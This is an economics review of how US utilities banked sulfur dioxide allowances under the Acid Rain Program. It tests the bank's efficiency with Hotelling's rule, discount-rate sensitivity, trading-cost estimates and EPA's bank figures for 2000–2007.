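A rough calculation supports this. EPRI had overestimated counterfactual emissions by about 1.9 million tons a year, including about 1.6 million tons from Phase I units. If utilities had kept to their original plans, the Phase I error would have added 8 million allowances over five years to the 8 million EPRI expected, for a bank of about 16 million. The actual bank was more than 4 million smaller, so utilities must have dropped a good part of their planned cuts.

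The incentive to save also remained despite the error. If counterfactual emissions are 10 percent lower in both phases, the marginal costs in the first table fall from $55 to $25 in Phase I and from $180 to $138 in Phase II. Utilities need to cut much less, but the cost gap between the phases only narrows from $125 to $112. When Ellerman and Montero varied counterfactual emissions by 20 percent in either direction in their full model, the bank at the end of 1999 stayed between 11.1 and 12.1 million allowances. This result holds only if companies can change their plans freely. Otherwise, all the allowances freed by unneeded abatement go into the bank.

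Their main evidence that utilities could change course is that abatement from switching to lower-sulfur coal rose from 2.19 million tons in 1995 to 2.74 million in 1999, as allowance prices recovered. Abatement from scrubbers grew by less than 0.1 million tons. By 1999 the industry had already banked almost 10 million allowances, and the shorter coal contracts from 1993 and 1994 should have expired. Companies with unwanted allowances would have gone back to cheaper, higher-sulfur coal, but utilities cut emissions further and saved more allowances.

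But part of that increase may have had nothing to do with allowances. To calculate what emissions would have been without the program, Ellerman and Montero hold each unit's emission rate at its 1993 level. If western coal kept getting cheaper after 1993, they count as abatement some switches that utilities would have made anyway.

The accidental part of the bank was therefore probably between almost nothing, as the 2005 paper implies, and about 3 million allowances, the amount that irreversible commitments add in the 1998 model. Even at the higher figure, about three-quarters of the bank had other causes. Some of that three-quarters came from generous allocations, but companies still chose to hold those allowances for Phase II.

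The forecasting error had a clearer effect on how utilities cut emissions. Ellerman and Montero suggest that with perfect foresight, scrubbers might have supplied closer to 35 percent of abatement in 1995 instead of 44 percent, with low-sulfur coal making up the difference. Where switching coal cost anything, it averaged $153 per ton of sulfur dioxide removed that year, compared with $267 for the new scrubbers.

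## Was the bank too big?

Early observers of the program, including Ellerman and Montero, believed that utilities had saved too many allowances. The two later calculated the bank that would have minimized the industry's costs and found that it was almost the same size as the actual one. This result depends heavily on the discount rate. It holds at about 4 percent a year, but at 6 percent the ideal bank would have been over 2 million allowances smaller than the actual one. Studies of allowance prices are also less favorable to the utilities' banking decisions, especially for the years when the bank was growing.

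"Too big" here means only that the bank cost companies more than necessary under the caps Congress had set. A utility that banks too many allowances has paid for cuts in 1996 that would have been cheaper, in present value, in 2006. People living downwind may still be better off, because they breathe cleaner air ten years sooner.

### The early view

Utilities had overestimated their counterfactual emissions and could not unbuild their scrubbers, so it seemed that the allowances freed by the unneeded cuts had ended up in the bank. Ellerman had taken this view in a 1998 paper with Anne Smith and Jeremy Platt, and again in the book *Markets for Clean Air* (2000). The 1998 price model by Montero and Ellerman also suggested this.

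In 2002, Ellerman and Montero became the first to compare the bank with a calculated ideal. They used seven years of data and called the result "surprisingly efficient". Their 2005 paper added an eighth year of data, reached the same conclusion, and traced the earlier view that the bank was too big to two mistakes. Economists had assumed that misjudging what emissions would have been without the program would change the bank a great deal, and they had underestimated utilities' ability to cancel or reverse their plans.

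### Calculating the ideal bank

Ellerman and Montero treat the bank like a stock of oil in the ground. In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling worked out how fast the price of such a resource must rise for its owners to save some of it for later. Allowances are easier to analyze than oil because they cost nothing to extract or store.

Let P(t) be the price of an allowance t years after the start of 1995. A company that holds an allowance gives up the return it could earn by selling it and investing the money. It will therefore hold allowances only if

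expected growth rate of P = ρ = r + β × (rₘ − r)

Here r is the risk-free interest rate, rₘ is the expected return on the stock market, beta (β) measures how closely the return on allowances follows the stock market, and ρ is the resulting risk-adjusted discount rate. If companies expected the price to rise faster than ρ, they would buy allowances to hold, which would raise today's price until the advantage disappeared. If they expected a slower rise, they would sell.

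At every moment, companies also cut emissions until avoiding one more ton costs as much as buying an allowance:

P(t) = α × q(t)

q(t) is abatement in millions of tons a year, and α is the slope of the marginal cost line. Since the price grows at the rate ρ, abatement must also grow at ρ within each phase.

The companies can use only the allowances that exist. If the bank runs out at time τ, then between the start of the program and τ

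total of [u(t) − q(t)] = total of a(t)

where u(t) is counterfactual emissions and a(t) is the number of allowances issued. The left side is total emissions.

After that, companies have to live within each year's issue, so abatement must fill the whole gap between counterfactual emissions and the cap:

q(τ) = u(τ) − a(τ)

These conditions determine the entire path. For any trial value of τ, the last equation gives abatement at that date, and discounting backward at ρ gives abatement in every earlier year. Only one value of τ makes the resulting total emissions equal the allowances issued.

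### A worked solution

The inputs are the same ones used to estimate the jump in costs in 2000. Counterfactual emissions are 9.07 million tons a year for the Phase I units and 15.79 million for all units, growing by 0.65 percent a year, and the average caps are 7.62 and 9.39 million allowances, respectively. Ellerman and Montero took the growth rate from an EPA forecast of the early 1990s. Other forecasts of the time ranged from 1.25 percent growth to a slow decline.

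Marginal cost again rises in a straight line, as in EPRI's early cost charts. The dollar values of α cancel out of the bank calculation, leaving only the ratio of the Phase II slope to the Phase I slope, which is 0.83. At any given allowance price, the Phase I units therefore supply 83 percent of all abatement.

At a discount rate of 4 percent, the bank lasts about 16.5 years, until mid-2011. By then, counterfactual emissions have grown to about 17.6 million tons a year, so companies must abate about 8.2 million tons to stay within 9.39 million allowances. Discounting that abatement back to the start of 2000 gives 5.2 million tons. Phase I units account for 4.3 million of those tons, and discounting their share for another five years gives 3.5 million tons at the start of 1995.

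Over Phase I, the units cut emissions by 19.4 million tons, from the 46.1 million they would otherwise have emitted to 26.7 million. Companies receive 38.1 million allowances and save the 11.4 million they don't use.

The actual bank was about 11.6 million allowances. The calculated timing of emissions is also close to the actual timing. Calculated emissions fall from about 5.6 million tons a year at the start of 1995 to 5.1 million at the end of 1999, while EPA measured 5.3 million tons for 1995 and 4.9 million for 1999.

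The calculation of the ideal bank takes the allocations as given, including 3.5 million bonus allowances for scrubbers. Without that bonus, the same method gives an ideal bank of about 8.7 million. A company that receives extra allowances early has good reason to save most of them for the tighter cap, so part of the ideal bank's size comes from Congress's decision to give out extra allowances.

### Choosing the discount rate

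A good match at 4 percent means little unless 4 percent is a reasonable rate. To find out how risky allowances were, Ellerman and Montero compared monthly returns on them from August 1994 to December 2003 with returns on the S&P 500. They estimated a beta of 0.17 (standard error 0.14), meaning that allowances gained an average of 1.7 percent when the stock market rose by 10 percent. With the NASDAQ index, beta was 0.09 (standard error 0.08). Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, and shorter periods gave the same result.

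This surprised them, but it makes sense because allowance prices depend on factors that hardly affect the stock market as a whole, such as the price difference between high- and low-sulfur coal or other rules about sulfur dioxide. Investors can therefore spread the risk of holding allowances across other assets and don't need much extra return for it. Ellerman and Montero concluded that the risk premium was at most half a percentage point.

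The last input is the risk-free rate. Inflation-indexed Treasury notes did not exist before 1997, so Ellerman and Montero calculated it by subtracting an estimate of expected inflation from ten-year Treasury yields. Their results ranged from 2 to 5 percent in the years when utilities were making their plans, and they chose 3.5 percent for 1993–96. At that rate, the ideal bank is 12.1 million allowances, half a million more than companies saved.

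Solving the same equations at other rates shows how much depends on this choice.

| Real discount rate | Ideal bank at end of 1999 (millions) | Year the bank runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 13.0 | 2015 |
| 3.5% | 12.1 | 2013 |
| 4% | 11.4 | 2011 |
| 5% | 10.2 | 2009 |
| 6% | 9.3 | 2007 |
| 9% | 7.2 | 2005 |

The statistical evidence for a low rate is not very precise. The standard error is 0.14, so beta could plausibly be as high as 0.45. If investors expect stocks to return five percentage points more than Treasury notes, a beta of 0.45 would add more than two points to the discount rate. The ideal bank would then be between 9 and 10 million allowances.

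Companies may also have used a different discount rate from the one used in finance theory. A utility that required a 9 percent return on its power plants might have required the same return on its allowances, though in theory the rate should depend on the risk of the asset and not on who owns it. If most utilities did this, they should have wanted a bank of only about 7 million allowances, and the other 4 million or so would have to be a mistake.

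This makes it hard to rule out the older view from the size of the bank alone. An industry that discounted at 4 percent and made no mistakes would have saved about 11.4 million allowances. An industry that discounted at 6 percent would have wanted 9.3 million, but scrubbers and coal contracts it couldn't undo could have left it with about 11.6 million, nearly the same amount. The further switching to low-sulfur coal during Phase I is better evidence against a large accidental surplus.

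### Other inputs that could change the verdict

Expected growth in emissions matters about as much as the discount rate. A company that expects emissions to grow quickly expects a larger gap under the Phase II cap, and saves more for it. Each of these pairs produces an ideal bank of about 11.4 million:

| Expected growth in counterfactual emissions | Real discount rate |
|---|---|
| 0% a year | 2.3% |
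| 0.65% a year | 4.0% |
| 1.25% a year | 5.5% |

Ellerman and Montero acknowledge that other pairs would fit about as well as theirs. Nobody recorded what growth the utilities expected, so the right pair cannot be determined from the size of the bank. But all three pairs are plausible, which counts in favor of Ellerman and Montero's conclusion. A bank of 5 million or 20 million allowances would have been much harder to explain.

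With hindsight, one could even argue that companies saved too little. Ellerman and Montero estimate that counterfactual emissions grew by 1.63 percent a year from 1993 to 2002, faster than any of the early forecasts they cite. If utilities had foreseen this growth and expected it to continue, the ideal bank at 4 percent would have been about 15.6 million allowances. It is unfair to judge companies by growth that no forecaster predicted, but the ideal size of the bank depends heavily on the growth they expected.

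The ratio of 0.83 is less reliable than it looks. It reflects the cuts that utilities made in 2000–2002, so it is right only if they had already divided those cuts between plants in the cheapest way. If utilities built too many scrubbers at Phase I plants because they had expected high allowance prices, those plants' share of abatement would be too high. Ellerman and Montero found that the observed variation in the ratio, from 0.81 to 0.84, changed the bank by less than 2 percent. But a true ratio of 0.70 would reduce the ideal bank to about 9 million allowances.

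One simplification works in the other direction, making the model's bank too small. In the model, companies run the bank down to zero, but in practice they would keep some allowances for an unusually hot summer or a broken scrubber. Ellerman and Montero found that even a permanent reserve of 1.8 million allowances would raise the bank at the end of Phase I by less than 2 percent.

Their data are also totals for the whole industry. If one utility saved a million allowances too many and another saved a million too few, the total would look right even though both companies wasted money. *Testing the efficiency of a tradeable permits market* (2009) defends using totals by arguing that when a cap tightens over time, the path of the overall bank is enough to detect weak participation in the market or the use of market power. Those are two important ways a market can fail, but the argument doesn't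 cover offsetting errors by individual companies.

Ellerman and Montero describe the banking as "reasonably efficient", though not in any exact sense, and accept that some companies may have hoarded allowances or sold them off too quickly.

### Why a large forecasting error hardly changed the bank

Errors of up to 20 percent in counterfactual emissions barely change the ideal bank. The table shows Ellerman and Montero's calculations for 1995, with prices in 1995 dollars and quantities in millions.

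| Counterfactual emissions | Allowance price, 1995 | Tons abated, 1995 | Allowances saved, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% higher | $162 | 5.41 | 2.11 |
| 10% higher | $134 | 4.48 | 2.09 |
| Base case | $107 | 3.57 | 2.09 |
| 10% lower | $80 | 2.67 | 2.10 |
| 20% lower | $54 | 1.81 | 2.15 |

The price triples from the bottom row to the top, and so does abatement. The number of allowances saved barely moves. (Companies really saved 3.44 million that year because EPA issued more allowances in 1995 than the five-year average in the model.)

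In the two extreme cases, counterfactual emissions from the Phase I units differ by about 18 million tons over the five years, but the banks at the end of 1999 differ by only about a million allowances.

This is because utilities cut emissions for two purposes. Some cuts bring emissions down to this year's cap, and the size of these cuts changes almost one for one with counterfactual emissions. The rest save allowances for Phase II. The number saved depends on the cost gap between the phases, which such an error changes only a little.

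How the gap changes depends on which units Phase I covers. In an example from Ellerman and Montero, the Phase I units produce half of all emissions. Without banking, the Phase I units have to cut 5 tons when Phase II begins, and the full set of units has to cut 15. If counterfactual emissions are 5 tons higher than expected, the required cuts rise to 7.5 and 20 tons.

If the Phase I units also have half of the abatement opportunities, marginal cost rises from $5.00 to $7.50 in Phase I and from $7.50 to $10.00 in Phase II, so the gap stays at $2.50. If they have three-quarters of the opportunities, the other units bring many emissions into Phase II but few cheap ways to cut them. Marginal cost in Phase II then rises from $11.25 to $15.00, and the gap grows from $6.25 to $7.50.

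The general rule, for a small increase in counterfactual emissions, is that the dollar gap widens in proportion to

(Phase I units' share of abatement opportunities) − (their share of emissions)

In the Acid Rain Program this is 0.83 − 0.57 = 0.26. The large, dirty units in Phase I also had the most sulfur to remove.

A wider dollar gap between Phase I and Phase II costs encourages saving, but a higher price level discourages it. Saving is profitable only while the Phase II cost exceeds the Phase I cost by more than the interest, which is a percentage of the Phase I cost. A gap of $125 is therefore a strong reason to save when the Phase I cost is $55, and a weaker one when that cost is $150. In the Acid Rain Program, the two effects nearly cancel, so raising counterfactual emissions by a million tons a year adds only about 230,000 allowances to the bank at the end of Phase I.

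In a program that covered the same units throughout and only tightened the cap, the dollar gap would instead stay the same as emissions rose, leaving only the effect of the higher price level. With the same growth rate, discount rate and length of banking period, each extra million tons a year would reduce the bank by about a million allowances. Companies that overestimated emissions by 20 percent, or about 3 million tons, should then save roughly 3 million more allowances than they had planned. The robustness therefore comes from Congress's choice of plants, and probably from luck, since there is no sign that Congress considered banking when it made that choice. It also depends on utilities being able to cancel cuts they no longer need.

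### Did prices rise as the theory requires?

The ideal bank is almost the same size whether allowances cost $54 or $162, so companies could have badly misjudged the value of allowances and still saved about the right number. A bank of the right size is therefore poor evidence that they had the price right.

In a workshop paper in EPA's *Market Mechanisms and Incentives* (2006), Gloria Helfand, Michael Moore and Yimin Liu of the University of Michigan tested whether monthly allowance prices rose at the rate of interest, as Hotelling's rule requires when companies are holding a bank. They used prices from August 1994 to December 2003, and stopped there because EPA proposed a much tighter cap in January 2004, which changed the market.

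Alberola and Chevallier (2007), in *European carbon prices and banking restrictions*, set out a version of the test, which they borrowed to study carbon allowances:

change in price = c + b₁ × (risk-free rate × price) + b₂ × (excess stock return × price) + surprise

The excess stock return is the amount by which the stock market beats the risk-free rate. If the rule holds, b₁ equals 1, meaning the price rises by the risk-free rate after allowing for risk. The coefficient b₂ is the same beta that Ellerman and Montero estimated. The constant c reflects the convenience yield, which is the benefit of having an allowance on hand when an unexpected need arises. Owners who get this benefit accept a slower rise in price.

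*Testing for Efficiency of the SO2 Allowance Market*, EPA's summary of the research grant, describes a plan to start with the basic rule and then add unexpected news, risk aversion and a wider choice of investments. In the finished analysis, Helfand, Moore and Liu included surprises in the markets for electricity, natural gas, labor and both kinds of coal. They also used a statistical procedure to identify two dates when the price trend changed, both in the late 1990s. With these additions, the model explained price movements much better, but tests in several versions of it still regularly rejected the rule. They concluded that the market had not been in competitive equilibrium, and called this "limited evidence of inefficiency".

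Their verdict differs from that of Ellerman and Montero, who saw a steady but erratic rise along a Hotelling path after early 1996 in a chart of nearly the same prices. The measured growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. Between the first EPA auction in March 1993, at $131, and 2001, when allowances averaged $185, the price rose by about 4 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. Starting from the March 1996 auction, at $66, the rise is about 21 percent a year. Between July 1998, when the price reached $197, and 2001, it fell.

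A formal test avoids this problem by using every month, but it has others. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the price should rise only about 0.4 percent a month, which is hard to detect when actual prices could drop from over $210 to under $140 within a year. Hotelling's rule also describes the price that companies expect, so a run of surprises in the same direction, such as repeated news that low-sulfur coal is cheaper than people thought, can push the actual price off the path even if everyone's expectations were reasonable. Helfand, Moore and Liu tried to control for such surprises, but capturing all of them is difficult.

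### The discount on later vintages

EPA's auction prices are a more direct sign that something was wrong, and reading them doesn't require a regression. The auctions sell two kinds of allowance side by side, one that companies can use immediately and one that they can't use for seven years. If the bank is certain to last another seven years, the two should cost almost the same, since a company can save the first kind until it needs it.

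Helfand, Moore and Liu report that in the auctions through March 1998, later allowances sold for 4.3 to 5.8 percent less than current ones. Private trading also looked healthy, with traders dealing in allowances up to three years ahead in July 1995 and six to eight years ahead from 1996. But the auction discount jumped to 16.5 percent, or $33, in March 1999 and reached 56.1 percent a year later. It remained high and peaked at 62.3 percent in 2005.

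Expected scarcity cannot explain a discount of 56 percent. In Ellerman and Montero's model, allowance prices rise by about 1.3 percent a year after the bank runs out. The bank was near its largest ever in March 2000, but even if it had run out that month, an allowance for 2007 would have been worth only about 17 percent less than a current one, at a discount rate of 4 percent.

A utility that meant to hold a saved allowance until 2007 could have sold it, bought one for 2007 at less than half the price, and kept the difference. Many companies presumably held allowances for about that long, so they either passed up a large profit or placed a high value on being able to use an allowance at any time. Helfand, Moore and Liu prefer the second explanation and see the discount as a sign of growing uncertainty. It may also be that few bidders wanted distant vintages, and that prices in a small auction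 didn't reflect what companies would have paid for large amounts.

Boutabba's *Investigating efficiency in the U.S sulfur dioxide permit market* also found missed opportunities, in this case in sulfur dioxide futures, which are contracts to trade allowances at a set price on a later date. Futures prices were biased predictions of what allowances would cost.

### Prices in the years when the bank grew

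In *Market efficiency and the U.S. market for sulfur dioxide allowances*, Hitaj and Stocking (2016) asked whether allowance prices from 1994 to 2009 responded to the things that should determine the cost of cutting emissions, such as the prices of high- and low-sulfur coal. They found that prices behaved in ways "not inconsistent with an efficient market" after the first few years and until a court decision unsettled the market in mid-2008.

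The first few years are a problem because companies saved most of the allowances then. An earlier version of the study, *Market Efficiency and the U.S. Market for Sulfur Dioxide Allowances* (2014), stated more bluntly that prices did not reflect marginal abatement costs for the first several years. It also found that every type of announcement by the program's administrator made prices more volatile, and suggested that the administrator might communicate with the market more like a central bank does.

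Prices also did not always follow costs after the market matured. An EPA white paper (2009) found that in late 2005 and early 2006, allowance prices temporarily rose above the level the agency could justify with its models.

Chen (2018) offers a possible reason for the weak early link between prices and costs. Chen used the allowance trades, coal quality and investments of coal-dependent private utilities from 1995 to 2003 to infer what the utilities believed about allowance prices. At first they underestimated how much prices depended on market fundamentals, but over time their beliefs moved closer to how prices actually behaved. Chen estimates that their mistaken beliefs cost them around 10 percent of their profits in the first five years.

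This is compatible with a bank of about the right size. In Ellerman and Montero's model, companies can be wrong by half about the price of an allowance and still save nearly the same number, as long as they recognize that Phase II will be more expensive. Utilities told GAO before the program began that they expected Phase II to be more expensive. Their mistakes about prices would have affected other decisions more, such as whether to build a scrubber or buy allowances from another company.

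## Did individual companies bank as a cost minimiser would?

Individual companies did not quite bank as a cost minimiser would. Most traded allowances, but not enough to even out their costs, so some paid far more than others to avoid a ton of sulfur dioxide. By one estimate, the waste came to $814 million from 1995 to 2003, roughly a tenth of what the industry spent on cutting emissions. Very little of that came from the overall timing of the cuts, so the estimate is consistent with the finding that the total bank was about the right size.

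Ellerman and Montero concluded that "firms use banking provisions in a rational and predictable way", but their data were industry totals, which can't show how individual firms behaved. They and their MIT colleagues started a database of each company's trades, but *Evaluation of Phase II Compliance with Title IV*, the final report to EPA by Ellerman, Joskow and colleagues, described the work as incomplete.

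### How two wrongs can make a right total

Suppose that, without the program, two identical companies would each emit 100,000 tons in both Phase I and Phase II. Each receives 80,000 allowances for Phase I and 40,000 for Phase II. The marginal abatement cost, which is the cost of cutting one more ton, starts at zero and rises by $4 for every thousand tons a company cuts, so it reaches $160 at a cut of 40,000 tons. The example ignores interest and treats each phase as a single period.

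The cheapest plan is for both companies to cut 40,000 tons in each phase. Suppose instead that one hoards allowances and the other uses its whole Phase I allocation. Quantities are in thousands of tons or allowances.

| | Each company, cheapest plan | Hoarder | Over-user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I cut | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Phase I emissions | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Saved for Phase II | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Phase II cut | 40 | 20 | 60 |
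| Phase II emissions | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Total cost | $6.4 million | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |

Either way, the two companies together save 40,000 allowances and emit 120,000 tons in each phase, so an economist who saw only the totals would miss the extra cost. The companies have spent $16.0 million instead of $12.8 million, because in Phase I the hoarder was paying up to $240 to avoid a ton while the other company could have avoided one for $80.

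The waste grows with the square of the error. If each company had been off by 10,000 tons instead of 20,000, they would have wasted $0.8 million instead of $3.2 million.

Holding a lot of allowances is not wasteful in itself. The hoarder could cut only 40,000 tons in Phase I, buy 20,000 allowances from the other company, and sell them back in Phase II. It would still own the entire bank at the end of Phase I, and the total cost would be the minimum of $12.8 million. *Dynamic Incentives and Permit Market Equilibrium in Cap-and-Trade Regulation* (Toyama, 2023) makes the same general point that if trading is free, cost minimization does not determine which company should hold the bank. Finding waste requires comparing what different companies paid to avoid their last ton.

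### Who held the allowances

EPA's published totals group banked allowances by account type, which is a poor guide to who owned them. According to EPA's *Acid Rain Program 2003 Progress Report* (2004), 3.43 million of the 7.59 million allowances banked at the end of 2003 were in generating units' accounts and 4.16 million were in general accounts. Utilities and traders can both hold general accounts, and the totals don't separate a power company's reserve there from a trader's inventory.

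The initial allocation was concentrated. Toyama's data cover 138 power companies, which received an average of about 56,000 allowances, twice the median of 28,000. The quartiles Toyama reports imply that the largest quarter of recipients received more than half of the total. These companies were therefore best placed to build up large reserves, though we can't tell from the allocation alone whether they did.

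A very large holder might also hoard allowances to push up the price. Liski and Montero (2011) looked for this among the four utilities with the largest allocations. According to Toyama's summary of the study, these utilities' trading did not fit a model of market power.

### How many companies relied on their own allowances

Toyama found that 91 percent of the companies traded at least once between 1995 and 2003, not counting transfers between plants with the same owner. In a given year, a company had a 73 percent chance of trading. Most of the companies that never traded were small.

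These figures probably make the market look more active than it was. A company that sold a hundred allowances counts as a trader even if it covered all of its emissions from its own allocation and saved the rest. The recorded activity also includes transfers between related parties, which made up 51 percent of the allowances transferred in 2003, according to EPA.

A company with enough saved allowances may have no reason to buy or sell, so a year without a trade is not a sign of a problem.

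Companies that wanted to trade could readily find intermediaries. Ellerman and colleagues found that brokers or traders handled about two-thirds of the allowances exchanged between unrelated companies. Some owners lent allowances and got them back with interest, also in allowances. Others swapped current allowances for a larger number of later ones, without using cash. A utility with a large reserve could therefore earn something from it without giving it up permanently.

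### Saving as insurance

A company that minimizes its expected costs may still save more allowances than it expects to need. Since it can't borrow allowances from future years, a shortage could force it to buy them when they are expensive.

Zhang's *Does Electricity Restructuring Benefit the Environment?* shows that uncertainty encourages even companies that don't mind risk to save allowances, because a shock that raises the allowance price has a larger effect than an equal shock in the other direction. Suppose an allowance will cost $150 next year without a shock, $250 after a bad shock and $130 after a good one. If one of the two shocks is certain to occur and they are equally likely, the expected price is $190. An allowance saved today is therefore worth more than if next year's price were certain to be $150, so the company should cut emissions further now and save more.

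Rousse and Sévi (2005), in *Behavioral Heterogeneity in the US Sulfur Dioxide Emissions Allowance Trading Program*, tested whether utilities facing more uncertainty saved more. They used data on 137 utilities in 2001 and measured saving roughly as

(allowances issued for 2001 + allowances carried into 2002 − expected emissions in 2002) ÷ emissions in 2001

Since a utility's allocation is about the same each year in Phase II, this is close to the number of years of emissions its reserve at the end of 2002 would cover.

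Utilities that relied more on coal did save more allowances, but the effect was small, only about 0.1 years of emissions for a utility with average exposure to coal. All the variables together, including size, revenue, type of owner and whether the state had opened its electricity market to competition, explained about a fifth of the differences in how much utilities saved. *Banking behavior under uncertainty* (Rousse and Sévi, 2006) also found a link between uncertainty and saving in data for 2001–2004.

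The 2005 result may be partly an artifact of how Rousse and Sévi measured exposure. They divided each utility's share of coal generation by its emission rate, so a clean coal utility counts as more exposed than a dirty one. A clean utility also tends to have allowances left over because it emits little, so it scores high on both exposure and saving whether or not it worries about the future. The paper is also unclear about the effect of size. Its table shows larger utilities saving slightly less, but its text describes the coefficient as slightly positive.

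Rousse and Sévi concluded that utilities held allowances to pursue higher profits, accepting extra risk, rather than to insure themselves. In their model, allowance prices are high when electricity demand is high, so a reserve of allowances gains value in years when the utility is already doing well and loses value in bad years, which makes profits less steady. This conclusion depends on their assumption that high prices and high demand go together. A utility worried about a broken scrubber would have good reason to hold a reserve for protection.

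### State regulators

In the program's early years, state regulators set the electricity rates of most utilities and decided what happened to their gains and losses on allowances. If a regulator passes sale proceeds on to customers, the utility gains nothing from selling and might as well keep its surplus allowances. If the regulator might not let the utility recover the cost of buying allowances, the utility has reason to cut its own emissions even when buying would be cheaper.

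Toyama, drawing on work by Montero (1998) and Arimura (2002), notes that regulation could also have the opposite effect. A utility allowed to earn a generous return on its allowance spending will want to buy more allowances. But unclear policies at many state commissions discouraged utilities from relying on the market. Regulated utilities also tend to prefer capital investments on which they can earn a return, so some may have built a scrubber when buying allowances would have cost less. Because scrubbers remove most of a boiler's sulfur, these utilities would have a large surplus of allowances.

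Protecting local coal could have had a similar effect. A utility under pressure to keep burning high-sulfur coal from its own state had to install a scrubber or buy allowances, so it could have become an unusually large saver or buyer of allowances for reasons unrelated to its costs.

In *Allowance Trading Activity and State Regulatory Rulings*, Bailey (1998) tested whether state regulation held back trading. Bailey found more trading in states whose commissions had issued rulings on allowances, but utilities in states without rulings traded too. This suggests that clear rules helped and that their absence was not a serious barrier. However, commissions may have issued rulings because their utilities already wanted to trade. The study also measured only trading activity, so utilities in a state with a lot of trading could still have banked too many or too few allowances.

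In an early review of the program, Burtraw (1996) thought regulation was enough of a problem to recommend that states reform their policies.

### Estimating the cost of trading

Toyama measured how reluctant companies were to trade, whatever the reason. The study combines EPA's records of emissions and allowance transfers with a broker's price index and data on nearly 300,000 coal deliveries.

In the model, a company decides whether to install scrubbers in 1995 and again in 2000. Each year it also chooses how much sulfur its coal contains, how many allowances to buy or sell, and how many to save. Its saved allowances follow the program's banking rule, with net purchases added to the allowances it receives.

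A company that trades allowances pays a one-time cost to enter the market, for example to hire someone who knows how to trade, and a further cost that rises with the number of allowances it trades in a year. The second cost could include brokers' fees, the trouble of finding a partner for a large deal, or the effects of managers' inexperience. Toyama does not model state regulation, but a utility that avoided trading because of its regulator would look like one with high trading costs.

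A company that minimizes its costs will buy cleaner coal until

marginal abatement cost = allowance price + marginal trading cost, if it is buying allowances

marginal abatement cost = allowance price − marginal trading cost, if it is selling them

Without trading costs, every company would cut emissions until avoiding another ton cost as much as buying an allowance. Toyama used the coal data to estimate what each company paid to avoid its last ton, then looked at how that cost varied with the number of allowances the company traded. To estimate the trading costs, Toyama worked backward from 2003 to calculate each company's best decisions at actual allowance prices, then chose the trading costs that best reproduced the companies' emissions, trades, banked allowances and scrubbers.

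The median marginal trading cost was $32 and the mean was $46, at a time when allowances mostly sold for between $100 and $200. With allowances at $150 and a trading cost of $32, a buyer would pay up to $182 to cut a ton of emissions, while a seller would pay only up to $118. Moving one ton of cuts from the buyer to the seller would save $64.

Doubling the size of a trade raised the marginal trading cost by nearly 40 percent, and company size made almost no difference to this cost. The estimated cost of entering the market averaged $640,000, but this estimate is imprecise because so few companies stayed out of the market.

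### How much money companies wasted

Toyama then simulated the years 1995–2003 under different rules. The table shows changes from the program as it actually worked.

| Simulation | Companies' costs | Health and environmental damage |
|---|---|---|
| No trading costs | −$814 million | −$2.44 billion |
| No carrying allowances from 1999 into 2000 | +$325 million | +$0.92 billion |
| Constant tax on emissions, same total emissions | −$773 million | −$3.11 billion |

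The $814 million is less than 1 percent of the $93.9 billion that the companies spent on generating electricity and cutting emissions, but most of that spending was on fuel they would have bought anyway. Ellerman and colleagues estimate that abatement cost about $750 million a year in Phase I and $1.0 to $1.5 billion a year in early Phase II. This adds up to about $7.8 to $9.8 billion over the nine years, so the waste was about 8 to 11 percent of the abatement cost. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different price years and cover different sets of companies.

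The tax simulation helps explain how this waste could exist alongside an efficient total. Under a tax, all companies have the same marginal cost, but that cost stays constant over time instead of rising with interest as it would under ideal banking. The tax still achieves 95 percent of the possible savings, and ideal timing adds only another $41 million. In Toyama's model, then, nearly all of the waste comes from the wrong companies making the cuts.

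Toyama also takes the $41 million as a sign that banking would add little if trading had no costs. That inference is too strong, because a constant tax already spreads the cuts fairly evenly over the two phases, which is much of what banking does. Under a cap without banking, marginal cost would have jumped in 2000, and Toyama didn't simulate that case without trading costs.

The $325 million from the second simulation is a better measure of what banking was worth. A company that finds it expensive to trade with others can still save its own allowances for later years. Companies that relied on their own savings were therefore responding partly sensibly to high trading costs, although cheaper trading would have been better.

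Laboratory experiments also suggest that people miss some of the gains from banking. Cason and Gangadharan describe a study by Cronshaw and Brown Kruse (1999) in which subjects traded under rules modeled on the Acid Rain Program. When subjects could only bank allowances, they achieved about two-thirds of the possible savings.

### How far to trust the estimate

It is unclear from Toyama's model whether trading costs made the total bank too large or too small. Trading costs encourage sellers to keep their surplus, but discourage other companies from buying allowances to save. In the 2023 draft, the second effect is stronger, so companies would have saved more if trading had been free. Two earlier drafts, Toyama (2019) and Toyama (2020), concluded instead that trading costs made the bank too large. Toyama has been more consistent in claiming that banking softened the effect of trading costs,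 and this claim appears in the abstract of the published article, Toyama (2024).

The model also accounts for only part of the bank. Its companies finish 2003 with 2.9 million allowances, while EPA counted 7.6 million in all accounts. Brokers and utilities outside the sample held some of the rest. But Toyama assumes that companies knew future prices, so they had no reason to save allowances as insurance. The model may therefore understate how many they wanted to hold.

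The $814 million estimate could be too high. If one plant pays more for clean coal because of something the data don't capture, such as a poor rail connection, Toyama's method counts the difference as a trading cost. The estimate also leaves out some kinds of waste, such as the costly mistakes about prices that Chen found, because the model assumes everyone knows the future.

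## How was the bank used after 2000, and what did that do to emissions?

Companies drew on the bank every year from 2000 through 2005, but slowly. It reached its lowest point at the end of 2005, when it still held more than half of the 11.6 million allowances saved in Phase I. It then grew again, reaching 6.84 million at the end of 2007. From 2000 through 2005, emissions exceeded each year's new allowances by 7 to 12 percent, but total emissions were still lower than in any year of Phase I.

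### The accounts for 2000–2007

The table combines figures, in millions, from EPA's annual reports for these years, including the *Acid Rain Program 2001 Progress Report* (2002), the *Acid Rain Program 2004 Progress Report* (2005) and the *Acid Rain Program 2005 Progress Report* (2006).

| Year | New allowances | Tons emitted | Added or used | Used, as share of new allowances | Bank at year's end |
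|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 9.97 | 11.20 | −1.23 | 12% | 10.38 |
| 2001 | 9.55 | 10.63 | −1.08 | 11% | 9.30 |
| 2002 | 9.54 | 10.19 | −0.65 | 7% | 8.65 |
| 2003 | 9.54 | 10.60 | −1.05 | 11% | 7.59 |
| 2004 | 9.54 | 10.26 | −0.72 | 8% | 6.86 |
| 2005 | 9.54 | 10.22 | −0.68 | 7% | 6.16 |
| 2006 | 9.54 | 9.39 | +0.15 | | 6.26 |
| 2007 | 9.54 | 8.93 | +0.61 | | 6.84 |

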